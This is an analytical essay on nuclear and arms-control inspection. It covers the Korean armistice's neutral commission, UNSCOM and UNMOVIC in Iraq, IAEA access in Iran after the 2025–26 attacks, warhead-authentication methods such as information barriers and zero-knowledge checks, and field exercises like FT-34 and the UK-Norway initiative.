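One of CNN's sources said that China had first raised the idea that it and the United States visit each other's nuclear facilities. The Shanghai news outlet Guancha (观察者网) noted in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) that Reuters could not verify the report and that the Chinese government had not responded publicly. Guancha interpreted the proposal as a way to build trust rather than a step towards the three-way arms talks with Russia that President Donald Trump wants. China rejects those talks because its arsenal of about 600 warheads is much smaller than the United States' arsenal of about 5,000.

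Paul Dean, a former American arms control official, told CNN that reciprocal visits would be "an extremely valuable confidence-building measure". Other former officials suspected that China had made the offer because it wanted a good atmosphere before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September. The two leaders did not discuss site visits at that meeting.

Each side would learn much less from visits like these than from an INF or New START inspection. Inspectors under those treaties had a list of declared weapons to check, and they chose the base or the missile themselves. Without a treaty, visitors would have no declaration to compare with what they saw, and the host could choose the buildings and the route. Visitors who found nothing suspicious would therefore learn little about the places they were not shown.

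Visits to test sites could be more useful, because the two countries have a specific dispute about testing. The United States accuses China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020 inside an underground cavity that muffled the shock. A tour of the surface would not settle that. Visitors would need to choose where to go and bring instruments, or leave some behind. An American official told CNN that the administration was working on a proposal to verify that no low-yield tests take place at nuclear sites, and might share it with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council before the end of 2026.

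## The record of neutral and international inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under treaties that both governments wanted. Neutral and international inspectors have often had harder assignments. They went to Korea after an armistice between armies that might have resumed fighting, to Iraq after its defeat in 1991, and to Iran, where Israel and the United States have since bombed sites the inspectors used to visit. In each country, someone with a stake in the result accused at least some of the inspectors of working for the enemy.

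### Korea's divided commission

The Korean armistice of July 1953 barred both sides from building up their forces. Each could bring in up to 35,000 soldiers a month, but only to replace others who left, and a new tank or aircraft could only replace a worn-out or destroyed one of the same type. All replacements had to pass through ten "ports of entry", five in the North and five in the South. The armistice text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), assigned a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to watch the ports.

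The commission had four members. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that had defended South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted a country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in the war. Poland and Czechoslovakia therefore qualified despite being close allies of the Soviet Union, so the commission was in practice a mixed body.

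The armistice had no rule for breaking a tie among the four. Each of the commission's 20 inspection teams was also split evenly between the two pairs of countries. Ten teams were stationed at the ports, and ten mobile teams waited near the commission's headquarters to investigate violations reported elsewhere. Each team reported as a whole, and a separate report by one member counted as "informational only".

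The findings then went to the Military Armistice Commission, which had five officers from each side and no chairman. This commission could not take final action on a report until the neutral commission had evaluated it. Officially establishing that North Korea had smuggled in a fighter aircraft would have required the Swedes and Swiss to persuade the Poles or Czechoslovaks, and then the American side to persuade North Korean and Chinese officers.

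Inspections in North Korea soon became a formality, according to the Swedish, Swiss and Korean accounts collected in Jonsson's *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (2006). North Korean officials wanted two hours' notice, showed the teams only shipments they had announced, and withheld the original documents. At Manpo the inspectors checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the declaration exactly. Sinanju had no traffic. In November 1953 Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, went with a party of about 30 to inspect two railway stations at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border. They found boxes of apples at one and scrap metal at the other.

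The United Nations Command suspected that weapons were entering by other routes. In October 1953 it asked the commission to send a mobile team to Uiju airfield, where it believed the North had brought in crated jet fighters after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members argued that one side could reject such a request, and then objected to its wording. When a team finally went, it found no crates. The Swiss member asked for the base's flight log to check when the fighters there had arrived, but the commander refused. The Czechoslovaks proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there since the war, but the Swedes and Swiss would not agree, so the commission sent no joint report.

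The commission had also failed to agree on a joint report in August, after North Korea and China complained about prison camps in the South. Outsiders could learn nothing from its silence in such cases. It would probably have stayed silent about Uiju whether or not the North had smuggled in the fighters.

The South was more open at first, though Grafström found the United Nations Command careless with its paperwork. But from April 1954 the Command imposed restrictions similar to those in the North. The Swedes and Swiss wanted teams to have as much freedom as possible at all the ports, according to a May 1954 letter listed in Dodis (1954), a database of Swiss diplomatic documents.

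Minister Real, the head of the Swiss delegation, thought that by 1956 the restrictions in the South were the main obstacle to the port inspections. His final report, Real (2023), *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real*, was written in 1956 and published in a collection of documents in 2023. The United Nations Command feared clashes between inspectors and angry South Koreans, and it had handed much of the work at the ports to South Korean services. It sometimes offered the inspectors a view from a helicopter instead of an inspection on the ground. Real thought these limits were hardly compatible with the armistice. His criticism is more credible because he was criticizing the side that had nominated Switzerland.

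The Poles and Czechoslovaks rarely complained about the South's restrictions, and Real supposed that they wanted above all to preserve the commission. In the North they insisted on physically inspecting every announced shipment, while teams in the South often checked only the papers. Real suspected them of gathering material to claim that inspections in the North were more effective. The number of shipments inspected would have supported that claim, but the North chose which shipments to announce.

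### Why the Korean teams withdrew

The United Nations Command came to believe that the commission restrained only the UN side. By the Command's count, it had filed 1,969 reports on weapons and other combat material, while the North had filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. South Korea's government had never accepted the commission as neutral. In August 1955 about 1,500 railway workers and war veterans tried to storm the inspectors' compound on Wolmi Island, and American troops held them back with tear gas.

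In his *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* that month, the American official Sebald set out three plans for ending inspections in the South. One would have given the North two months to comply fully and report all its past reinforcements. Sebald listed as an advantage that the North could not do this without admitting continual violations, so the inspections would almost certainly end. He also advised placing the "full onus" on the Communist side whichever plan Washington chose. American officials may have sincerely believed their complaints about the North, but by then they wanted to end the inspections rather than fix them.

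The commission had already proposed in May 1955 to cut the ports with teams from five to three on each side, and to staff each team from two countries instead of four (Dodis, 1955). Sweden and Switzerland thought nobody could do the job and would have liked to leave altogether. But as neutrals they had accepted the job from both sides, and they feared that leaving on American terms would damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union. In May 1956 a senior American diplomat reported that they would not withdraw unless both sides agreed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956).

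On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command announced that it was suspending the commission's work in the South. On the evening of 8 June a letter arrived telling the commission to remove its teams from the three southern ports the next day. The four members met after midnight and withdrew all six remaining port teams, including the three in the North. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Command defended the suspension as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken. But as Real pointed out, most of the alleged obstruction by the Poles and Czechoslovaks dated from before the autumn of 1955. In June 1957 the Command stopped observing the ban on new weapons, and nuclear-armed American missiles reached South Korea the following January.

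Fred Iklé, the RAND researcher who had criticised the 1961 test ban draft, later wrote that the commission was neither neutral nor supervisory. He blamed the even split in its membership for the first problem and North Korea's control of access for the second. A different membership would have fixed only the first. Four Swiss officers at Manpo would have seen the same four trains as the actual team, and Grafström thought that effective control would have required about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

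Under the armistice, joint teams of officers drawn equally from the two sides were also supposed to investigate violations in the demilitarised zone between their armies. Both sides nevertheless brought in combat soldiers wearing police armbands, and from 1959 the North began to fortify its checkpoints. Jonsson cites an adviser to the United Nations Command who says that North Korea and China had proposed the neutral commission in place of inspection by the two sides. The experience of the demilitarised zone suggests that inspection by the two sides would have met many of the same obstacles as the commission did.

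The commission continued without its inspectors. After 1957 both Koreas wanted it to stay, and a few officers kept compiling the figures the two sides supplied. North Korea changed its mind after communist rule ended in Czechoslovakia and Poland. It expelled the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995, arguing that they were no longer neutral.

### UNSCOM's lent inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check everything except the nuclear disarmament, which it assigned to the IAEA. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which also supplied it with intelligence.

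This help mattered because Iraq was hiding a good deal. For years it denied having made biological weapons. UNSCOM collected evidence that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. UNSCOM also supervised the destruction of many of the weapons that Iraq had not already destroyed.

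The same closeness to governments damaged UNSCOM. Iraq accused Americans on the teams of spying, briefly expelled them in 1997, and ended all cooperation the next year. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections for its own purposes. The Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, by the verification specialist Trevor Findlay, describes the spying allegations as an excuse for Iraq. The recordings that Coe and Vaynman examined suggest that Saddam Hussein's fear was also real.

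### UNMOVIC and the Amorim reforms

The Security Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, a Brazilian diplomat, how to continue without Iraq's cooperation. Its proposals shaped the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors as UN civil servants, partly to stop governments from planting intelligence officers among them. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, promised that intelligence would flow only from governments to inspectors. UNMOVIC also took over most of the inspectors' training, which now covered Iraqi history and culture because Iraq had accused UNSCOM's inspectors of insensitivity.

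| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent by governments | UN civil servants |
| Intelligence | Exchanged in both directions | From governments to inspectors only |
| Access | Iraq often blocked or delayed inspectors | Iraq opened every site, but delayed surveillance flights and obstructed private interviews |
| Main findings | Hidden programmes, including biological weapons | No hidden nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programmes; some missiles with too long a range |
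| Credibility | Damaged by links to US intelligence | Later investigation supported its findings, but they did not prevent the war |

UNMOVIC and its IAEA counterparts worked in Iraq for 111 days from late November 2002. UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before, and the IAEA made another 237. The inspectors first checked what had changed at known sites since 1998, and from mid-January they followed up leads from documents, earlier visits and intelligence. They had to leave in March 2003 because the United States and Britain were about to invade. By then they had inspected only seven sites in the southern third of the country.

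UNMOVIC found no banned biological or chemical programme still running, but it found that some missiles exceeded the permitted range and was destroying them when it had to leave. Blix told the Security Council that Iraq was cooperating well on access but was still evasive about its past. He identified at least 100 unanswered questions, many of them about anthrax and the nerve agent VX.

### Did independence weaken the inspectors?

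Some supporters of strict inspection thought Blix was giving up too much. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, agreed that inspectors should be impartial but called it a mistake to send nothing back to governments. For example, a defector might say that a factory contains equipment for making missile parts. If the inspectors report finding only dairy machinery, the government that passed on the claim can treat the defector's other stories with more suspicion. If they report finding the equipment, the government can trace the supplier and send better leads. According to the institute, many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s depended on such exchanges. It wanted the exchanges to continue under controlled rules, and it wanted to forbid governments to use inspectors for their own missions.

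Critics also worried about expertise. People who know nerve-gas plants from the inside often work for governments, and many would be more willing to join an inspection for a few weeks than to leave their jobs for a UN contract. UNMOVIC had an unusual chance to make up for this because Iraq kept it out for about three years, during which it trained its inspectors, studied UNSCOM's files and chose sites. An inspectorate that had to start at once would not have had that time.

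The main reply to both objections is that UNMOVIC got the right answer. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group had fairly free access to the country for more than six times as long, and it did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions. The Arms Control Association article adds that Washington failed to give the inspectors timely and reliable intelligence, and later turned out to have none. The inspectors did in effect send feedback through Blix's reports to the Security Council. American officials could see that the searches were not finding the weapons they expected, but they kept their estimates.

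UNMOVIC's record is strong evidence of its honesty, since it resisted pressure from Iraq and from some members of the Security Council, but weaker evidence of its ability to detect violations. UNSCOM had faced a government that was hiding whole programmes, while most of the weapons were gone by the time UNMOVIC arrived. Even a mediocre inspectorate could have found no biological weapons, because Iraq had none. The missiles were a better test, which UNMOVIC passed, but Iraq had not hidden them as it had once hidden its biological programme.

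The threat of war probably did much more than better staffing rules to improve inspectors' access to Iraq. Employing inspectors as civil servants deprived Iraq of its best argument for refusing them, but Iraq still kept UNMOVIC out for three years with the reforms already in place. It gave in after a unanimous Security Council threatened enforcement in November 2002 and American troops began gathering nearby. UNMOVIC also had smaller and more accurate detectors than its predecessor and could use commercial satellite pictures.

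UNMOVIC's independence was most useful to undecided governments. France and Russia later wanted to keep its expertise available to the UN, while the United States wanted to close it. The inspectors' credibility in the Security Council might have mattered a great deal if the Council alone had decided whether to go to war, but the American and British governments went to war without the Council's agreement.

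### Iran's removal of experienced inspectors

In September 2023 Iran used its legal right to withdraw consent for several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran and some had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. Iran said it was responding to political pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany on the agency's governing board.

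When Iran removed some of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, the agency's rules still let it send others, so no site became off limits as a result. But a newcomer may need years to learn what is normal in an enrichment plant, such as how operators route the pipes or which gaps in the records have a harmless explanation. The removals therefore made the agency's staff less able to notice anything wrong, though no less independent. Iraq's complaints about UNSCOM had concerned inspectors lent by governments, but Iran's action showed that a host could also punish other governments by removing the agency's own employees.

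### Iran after the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a justification, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. The agency carried out about a dozen inspections in the following months but none at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear sites again.

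Inspectors have since visited only the sites Iran has allowed. Grossi said in June 2026 that Tehran had chosen the sites, including the Bushehr power station, according to Iran International's *US blocks Iraqi oil tankers over alleged Iran tolls*. In August, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not visit damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In September, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

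In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said that its inspectors had visited Bushehr in September but had no access to any other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that a bomb needs. The agency does not know where that uranium is now. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the Israeli attack began.

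The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage it uses to track how much nuclear material a country has and where. It therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material to weapons. Libnanews points out that this is different from finding a diversion. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November that Grossi had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But outsiders watching for building work could miss a stock of uranium that fits in a few vehicles.

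On 29 November 2026 Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He also said that Iran did not object in principle to readmitting inspectors to all its facilities and had suspended access for wartime security, not secrecy, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. By early December, Iran and the agency had announced no date for the inspectors' return.

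### Iran's charges of partiality

Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the board in November that it was blaming the victim. According to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, he compared its silence about the attacks on Iran with the nearly ten resolutions that the board and the agency's General Conference passed after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in 1981. The contrast is a fair criticism of the governments that vote in those bodies, but it is not evidence that inspectors miscounted anything in Iran. The agency would still need to find the uranium even if the board condemned the attacks.

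Iran's more serious charge is that inspections help its enemies choose targets. According to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, by the Iranian news agency ABNA, Tehran says that the United States can obtain the inspectors' information and that nobody can guarantee it will not be used to plan strikes. Iran has also accused Grossi personally of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. It has published no conclusive proof, and both countries have powerful intelligence services of their own.

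Iran's fear does not depend on Grossi's honesty, because the agency reports to its member states, including the United States, and the contents of its confidential November report reached the press the same day. To confirm that the 440 kilograms still exist, an inspector has to see and measure them, and their location would be useful to an attacker. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security, and an international staff has not removed it.

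Managed access could help a little. For example, Iran could bring the uranium to a place of its choosing, let inspectors weigh it and then move it again. The inspectors would confirm the amount without learning where Iran normally stored it. But they would lose track of it as soon as it left, and they could not be sure that Iran had brought everything. A permanent seal or camera would let them keep track of the uranium, but it would also reveal where Iran stored it.

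Western governments answer that Iran remains bound by its safeguards agreement and that nothing technical now prevents inspections. Grossi made a similar argument to the Financial Times, saying the agency could not put a country in a separate category just because it had been through a war. He has a point, since any state that wanted to hide material could otherwise use a conflict as cover. He has also proposed returning to normal inspections gradually, which would let Iran check for leaks of information before revealing its most sensitive sites.

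### Access and the threat of force

Threats of force had opposite effects in Iraq and Iran. In late 2002 Saddam could hope that admitting inspectors would prevent an invasion. Iran had inspectors in its enrichment plants when Israel attacked in 2025, so it has less reason to believe that readmitting them would protect it. Its leaders can also point out that the United States invaded Iraq while UNMOVIC was getting into every site it asked to see. A threatened host is more likely to open a site if it expects to be safer with inspectors inside.

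The three cases show that an international staff can resist a great power and be right, as UNMOVIC was, and that an evenly divided commission can watch a port for years without producing a useful finding. They cannot show how often either happens. People study these cases because they ended in a quarrel or a war, while thousands of routine visits by international inspectors to reactors and chemical plants have attracted little attention.

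The record of neutral and international inspectors also cannot establish that American and Soviet inspectors did better because they were rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union were similar in strength and had both agreed to the rules, and each could close its bases to the other's inspectors if denied access. Iraq accepted inspection after losing a war and could not inspect anyone in return. If American officers had replaced UNMOVIC's inspectors in 2002, Saddam Hussein would have had even more reason to fear for his safety, and France and Russia would have had less reason to believe a finding that he was hiding weapons.

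A fair comparison of rival and international inspectors requires both to inspect the same country in the same years, as they do in Argentina and Brazil. Neither has publicly reported a diversion of nuclear material there, so the record cannot show which would be more likely to detect one.

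## Exercises in building equipment that both sides trust

An inspector who has to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead must trust a measurement without seeing all of it, no matter who sent them. Warheads give off gamma rays and neutrons, which a good detector can use to identify them. But the full reading may also reveal what the warhead is made of and something of its design, which its owner will not show to a rival. Showing it to a state without nuclear weapons could also breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

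The usual answer is an information barrier, which compares the full reading with a limit both sides have agreed and shows only pass or fail. If the limit were two kilograms of plutonium (an invented figure), a green light would come on for three kilograms or five, and the inspector could not tell which. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that a barrier good at hiding the host's secrets is just as good at hiding evidence that the device works. The inspector could not tell a working device from one wired to show green for everything.

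The inspectors therefore need authentication (proof that the reading is genuine), and the host needs certification (its own assurance that the device leaks nothing). Either is fairly easy to provide alone. Providing both is harder because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. If the host goes last, it could add a radio-controlled switch that turns on the green light, and if the inspectors do, they could add a chip that stores the full reading. Similar worries lay behind the Soviet objections to the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, and a meter on a rival's AI chips would raise them again.

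Confirming that something is *not* a warhead is easier, because there is no secret reading to protect when an object contains no nuclear material. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, propose that the United States and Russia start by inspecting a few pairs of empty warhead stores. The host could shroud sensitive objects, and the inspectors could run a radiation detector over the shrouds.

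### Joint design and random selection

For real warheads, MacArthur and his co-authors, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, suggest making several copies of the device. The two sides design it together, so that neither can include a part the other does not understand. The host then examines a batch of identical copies in private and certifies them all. The inspectors pick one at random to use near the warhead and take one or more others home, where they can take them apart and compare them with the agreed design. The host is the last to examine the copies in private, but it does not know then which one will be used.

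Suppose there are ten copies. The inspectors pick three to dismantle, then pick one of the other seven at random for use. If the host has altered one copy, the inspectors fail to dismantle it 70 per cent of the time, and they end up using it 10 per cent of the time. If the host has altered five, the inspectors miss all of them only 8 per cent of the time, and go on to use an altered copy 6 per cent of the time. The host has the best chance of getting an altered copy into use, 13 per cent, by altering two, but the inspectors then catch the host 53 per cent of the time.

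If the inspectors took six copies apart instead of three, their chance of catching a host that had altered one copy would rise from 30 to 60 per cent, but that copy would still have a one in ten chance of ending up in use. Only a bigger batch would lower that chance. Even so, dismantling three may be enough to deter cheating. With the stakes in the earlier Norland example (a gain of 10 from an undetected violation, a loss of 20 from a detected one), Norland would lose 5 on average by altering one copy.

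These calculations assume that dismantling reveals every alteration and that nobody tampers with the chosen copy between the draw and the inspection. The copy will be in the host's building, so the inspectors have to rely on seals and tamper-proof cases. They would also like to test it on a known object first, but a realistic one would contain kilograms of plutonium or uranium, and it is hard to put such an object in the machine without the host knowing which one it is. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practicalities of random selection are "not well understood".

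They also assume that both governments want the agreement to work, and they expect a host to show restraint because it will be the inspector on the next visit.

### What the 1967 field test found

The United States ran an early field test of inspection with its own people on both sides. In 1965 it had proposed that the two superpowers destroy nuclear weapons and transfer the material to peaceful uses, with the United States contributing 60,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the Soviet Union 40,000. Officials then wanted to know what inspectors would learn from watching the destruction. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), the commission's staff doubted the value of a field test, but the test, known as FT-34, went ahead.

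The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) gives the results of an exercise held between June and October 1967. Twenty-six inspectors, all but one of them serving officers, followed 40 real weapons and 32 fakes through four American plants. They worked at four levels of access, and specialists counted the classified facts that each level exposed over the whole process.

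| What inspectors could do with a weapon | Fakes identified | Real weapons identified | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the outside | 3% | 85% | 34 |
| Also look through access doors and use Geiger counters | 40% | 90% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma detectors | 53% | 92% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 62% | 95% | 112 |

The inspectors had instructions to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason not to, which explains much of the 3 per cent. The organisers had also built each type of fake to fail at a chosen level, and they expected one, an adapted Hawk missile warhead, to pass all four levels. The figures for fakes therefore reflect the quality of those particular fakes as much as the skill of the inspectors, and a government that meant to cheat might build better ones.

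Many of the leaks happened because nobody tried to prevent them. Inspectors could work out one weapon's radar frequency, for instance, by measuring an antenna on its surface. The agency estimated that a purpose-built plant with masked weapons would cut the number of exposed items from 34 to 1 at the lowest level of access, but only from 112 to 59 at the highest. At the lowest level, however, inspectors were mostly guessing.

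After the test, laboratory experts judged the same weapons from written descriptions. When the description covered complete access to the disassembly, they judged every weapon correctly. Some said they were only 99 per cent sure, because a flaw too small to see could stop a weapon from exploding at full strength. Other experts scored how much each level of access would be worth to a foreign country. On average, seeing the outside of a weapon scored about 9, seeing the X-rays 97 and complete access 445.

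In the laboratories where inspectors checked the uranium and plutonium taken from the weapons, plant staff secretly rigged 187 of the 504 operations. In some, they adjusted a mass spectrometer, which measures the proportions of a metal's isotopes, by remote control so that it showed 2 per cent too much uranium-235. The inspectors caught seven of the deceptions, mostly because the rigged equipment broke down or someone made a mistake. For example, one technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that a colleague had changed part of a machine the night before.

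Three professional scientists employed by the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant then repeated the uranium tests and caught none of the 12 deceptions they faced. Being next to the machines and having years of experience evidently did not make up for being unable to take them apart, and the agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory.

### A detector on a Soviet cruiser

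On 5 July 1989 the Soviet Union let a group of American physicists put their own detector on a missile launcher aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organised the visit. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990), neither superpower had ever knowingly let outsiders bring such a sensitive gamma detector so close to a warhead.

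The physicists saw the full reading, with no information barrier. In about ten minutes they had clear signs of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. They could also tell that all the uranium was highly enriched, that some of it had been recycled from reactors, and that there was almost no heavy metal between it and the detector. Fetter and von Hippel judged that none of this gave away sensitive design information. But the high enrichment and lack of shielding surprised the visitors, which suggests that a host may also struggle to predict what visitors will learn from an open measurement.

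Soviet scientists tested their own instruments. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in the companion paper to *The Black Sea Experiment*, describe a helicopter that detected the warhead's neutrons from about 30 metres and from nearly 80, where the signal was barely above the detection threshold. Another Soviet team sailed past with a large array of gamma counters and detected nothing.

The conditions were about as favourable as possible, because the launcher was unshielded and above deck and the hosts had pointed out where the warhead was. Belyaev and colleagues say that they did not consider concealment. They also report that the helicopter system had detected nuclear weapons on several American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979. Outsiders could not check these detections because the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny what its ships carried.

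### British inspectors in "Torland"

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint research by a state with nuclear weapons and one without on verifying warhead dismantlement. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes how they designed an information barrier together and each built one. The device was a gamma detector connected to a box of ordinary electronic parts. A green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant it was missing or there was too little of it. The box then deleted the data.

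The British and Norwegians tested the boxes in Norway in June 2009, after a familiarisation visit the previous December. To avoid spreading weapons knowledge, they swapped roles. Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear-armed country dismantling a bomb, and Britons played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". The bomb was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt. The inspectors handed over their phones and watches, went through a metal detector and wrote on numbered notepads, which their hosts read afterwards.

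Both barriers worked, but the host supplied all the equipment for the secure area. Its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched, and nobody authenticated any of it during the exercise. The inspectors in FT-34 had been in much the same position when they missed 180 deceptions.

In December 2010 the Norwegians inspected a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers had told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests but not volunteer help. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the weapon containers were made, so the Norwegians could not judge whether their seals would hold or whether someone could fool the detector. They also left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process. The hosts' ordinary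 caution made the visit inconclusive, even though they had no violation to hide.

In 2012 the two countries tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, using it to check whether the ratio of two isotopes was above an agreed threshold. They then made the analysis more accurate and tested the barrier again in 2014 on standard samples. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. They still called the device a research tool, and they had not solved the problem of using it on an unknown object in a working weapons plant.

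Larger groups have taken up the work. Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States ran further exercises between 2015 and 2019. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, founded in 2014, brings together many more states with and without nuclear weapons. Its members France and Germany held exercises at a research centre in Jülich in 2019 and 2022, in which international teams followed a stand-in for a warhead through a simulated dismantlement. Mayhew and colleagues expect a United Nations group of technical experts on the subject to start work in 2027.

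### What volunteers leave out

By early 2015, Britain and Norway had also worked with King's College London on six exercises for students from countries including Egypt, Russia and the United States. *Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling, 2014) describes a 2014 exercise in which students had to establish that nothing illegal had happened in a weapons store while its cameras were off during an emergency. British and Norwegian experts played the operators.

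The King's researchers used the exercises to distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, a paper from the project, concludes that the need to protect secrets probably makes complete confidence impossible, or at best very hard to reach. More recently, *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification as a Systems Problem* (McNeill, Borgo and colleagues, 2024) explores using game-like simulations of a whole weapons programme.

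Volunteers are good at finding practical faults, such as an ambiguous procedure or fire regulations that use up the time set aside for measurements. They can't show how much money and ingenuity a government would spend on a fake if national security depended on the deception, or whether an intelligence service would tamper with a component at the factory before either side had seen it. They also can't show whether a president would accept a green light from an enemy's building. The rigged laboratories of FT-34 came closest to real deception, but Americans were deceiving other Americans who knew that fakes were part of the test. On the *Slava*, the participants were from rival countries, but the hosts wanted the visitors to succeed.

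Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem with real secrets at stake. In the Trilateral Initiative, they developed information barriers so that the agency could check plutonium from dismantled weapons. Mayhew and colleagues report that the work lost political support before the three had settled how to authenticate the equipment. The technical problem was still unsolved after six years, though it is hard to say how much it contributed to the loss of support.

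### Zero-knowledge checks

An information barrier records the secret and then hides it, but some physicists have looked for a way to avoid recording it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed one in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), using the idea from cryptography of a proof that reveals only that a claim is true.

In one scheme, the inspectors compare the object with a warhead they already accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point, much as an X-ray film would. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the picture a genuine warhead would make. For example, if 300 neutrons would pass through at some point, the host loads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture.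 A fake that lets 450 neutrons through at that point produces 1,150, which stands out.

Because the host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake, it has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which one goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object being inspected. If the host has tailored one set to a fake, half the time that set ends up behind the reference warhead and reveals the cheating. A host that tried this with five fakes would escape detection only about 3 per cent of the time. The detectors can also be very simple, with no electronics to tamper with.

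Philippe and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes and could tell when two arrangements differed. In 2018 Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested a related method that uses high-energy photons instead of neutrons and scrambles the signal in a foil whose composition only the host knows. They distinguished objects containing depleted uranium from imitations containing lead. These experiments show that the measurements work on simple objects in a laboratory, but neither team used a real warhead or faced a host determined to cheat.

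Comparison also works only if the reference warhead is real. If the host supplies a fake as the reference and more fakes like it for the test, they will match. Inspectors might do better to take the reference from a deployed missile that they choose, much as New START inspectors chose which missile to check, because a country is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on.

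## Experiments on partisan observers and paid auditors

Nobody has randomly assigned rival inspectors to some military bases and neutral inspectors to others and compared what they found. The nearest evidence comes from polling stations, where political parties send observers to watch each other, and from factories, where auditors check the companies that pay them. Nuclear power companies also inspect each other's plants, but nobody has run an experiment on those inspections.

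### Party observers in Argentina

In Argentina's 2011 national elections, a party's vote was about 20 per cent higher at tables where it had an observer. That difference exaggerates the observers' effect, because parties find volunteers most easily where they are already popular. *Who monitors the monitor?* (Casas, Díaz and Trindade, 2017) separates the observers' effect from the parties' popularity by comparing tables within the same school. Officials assign each school's voters to tables alphabetically by surname, so neighbouring tables should have voters with similar politics. If a party regularly does better at the tables it watches than at others in the same school, the observer is probably the reason.

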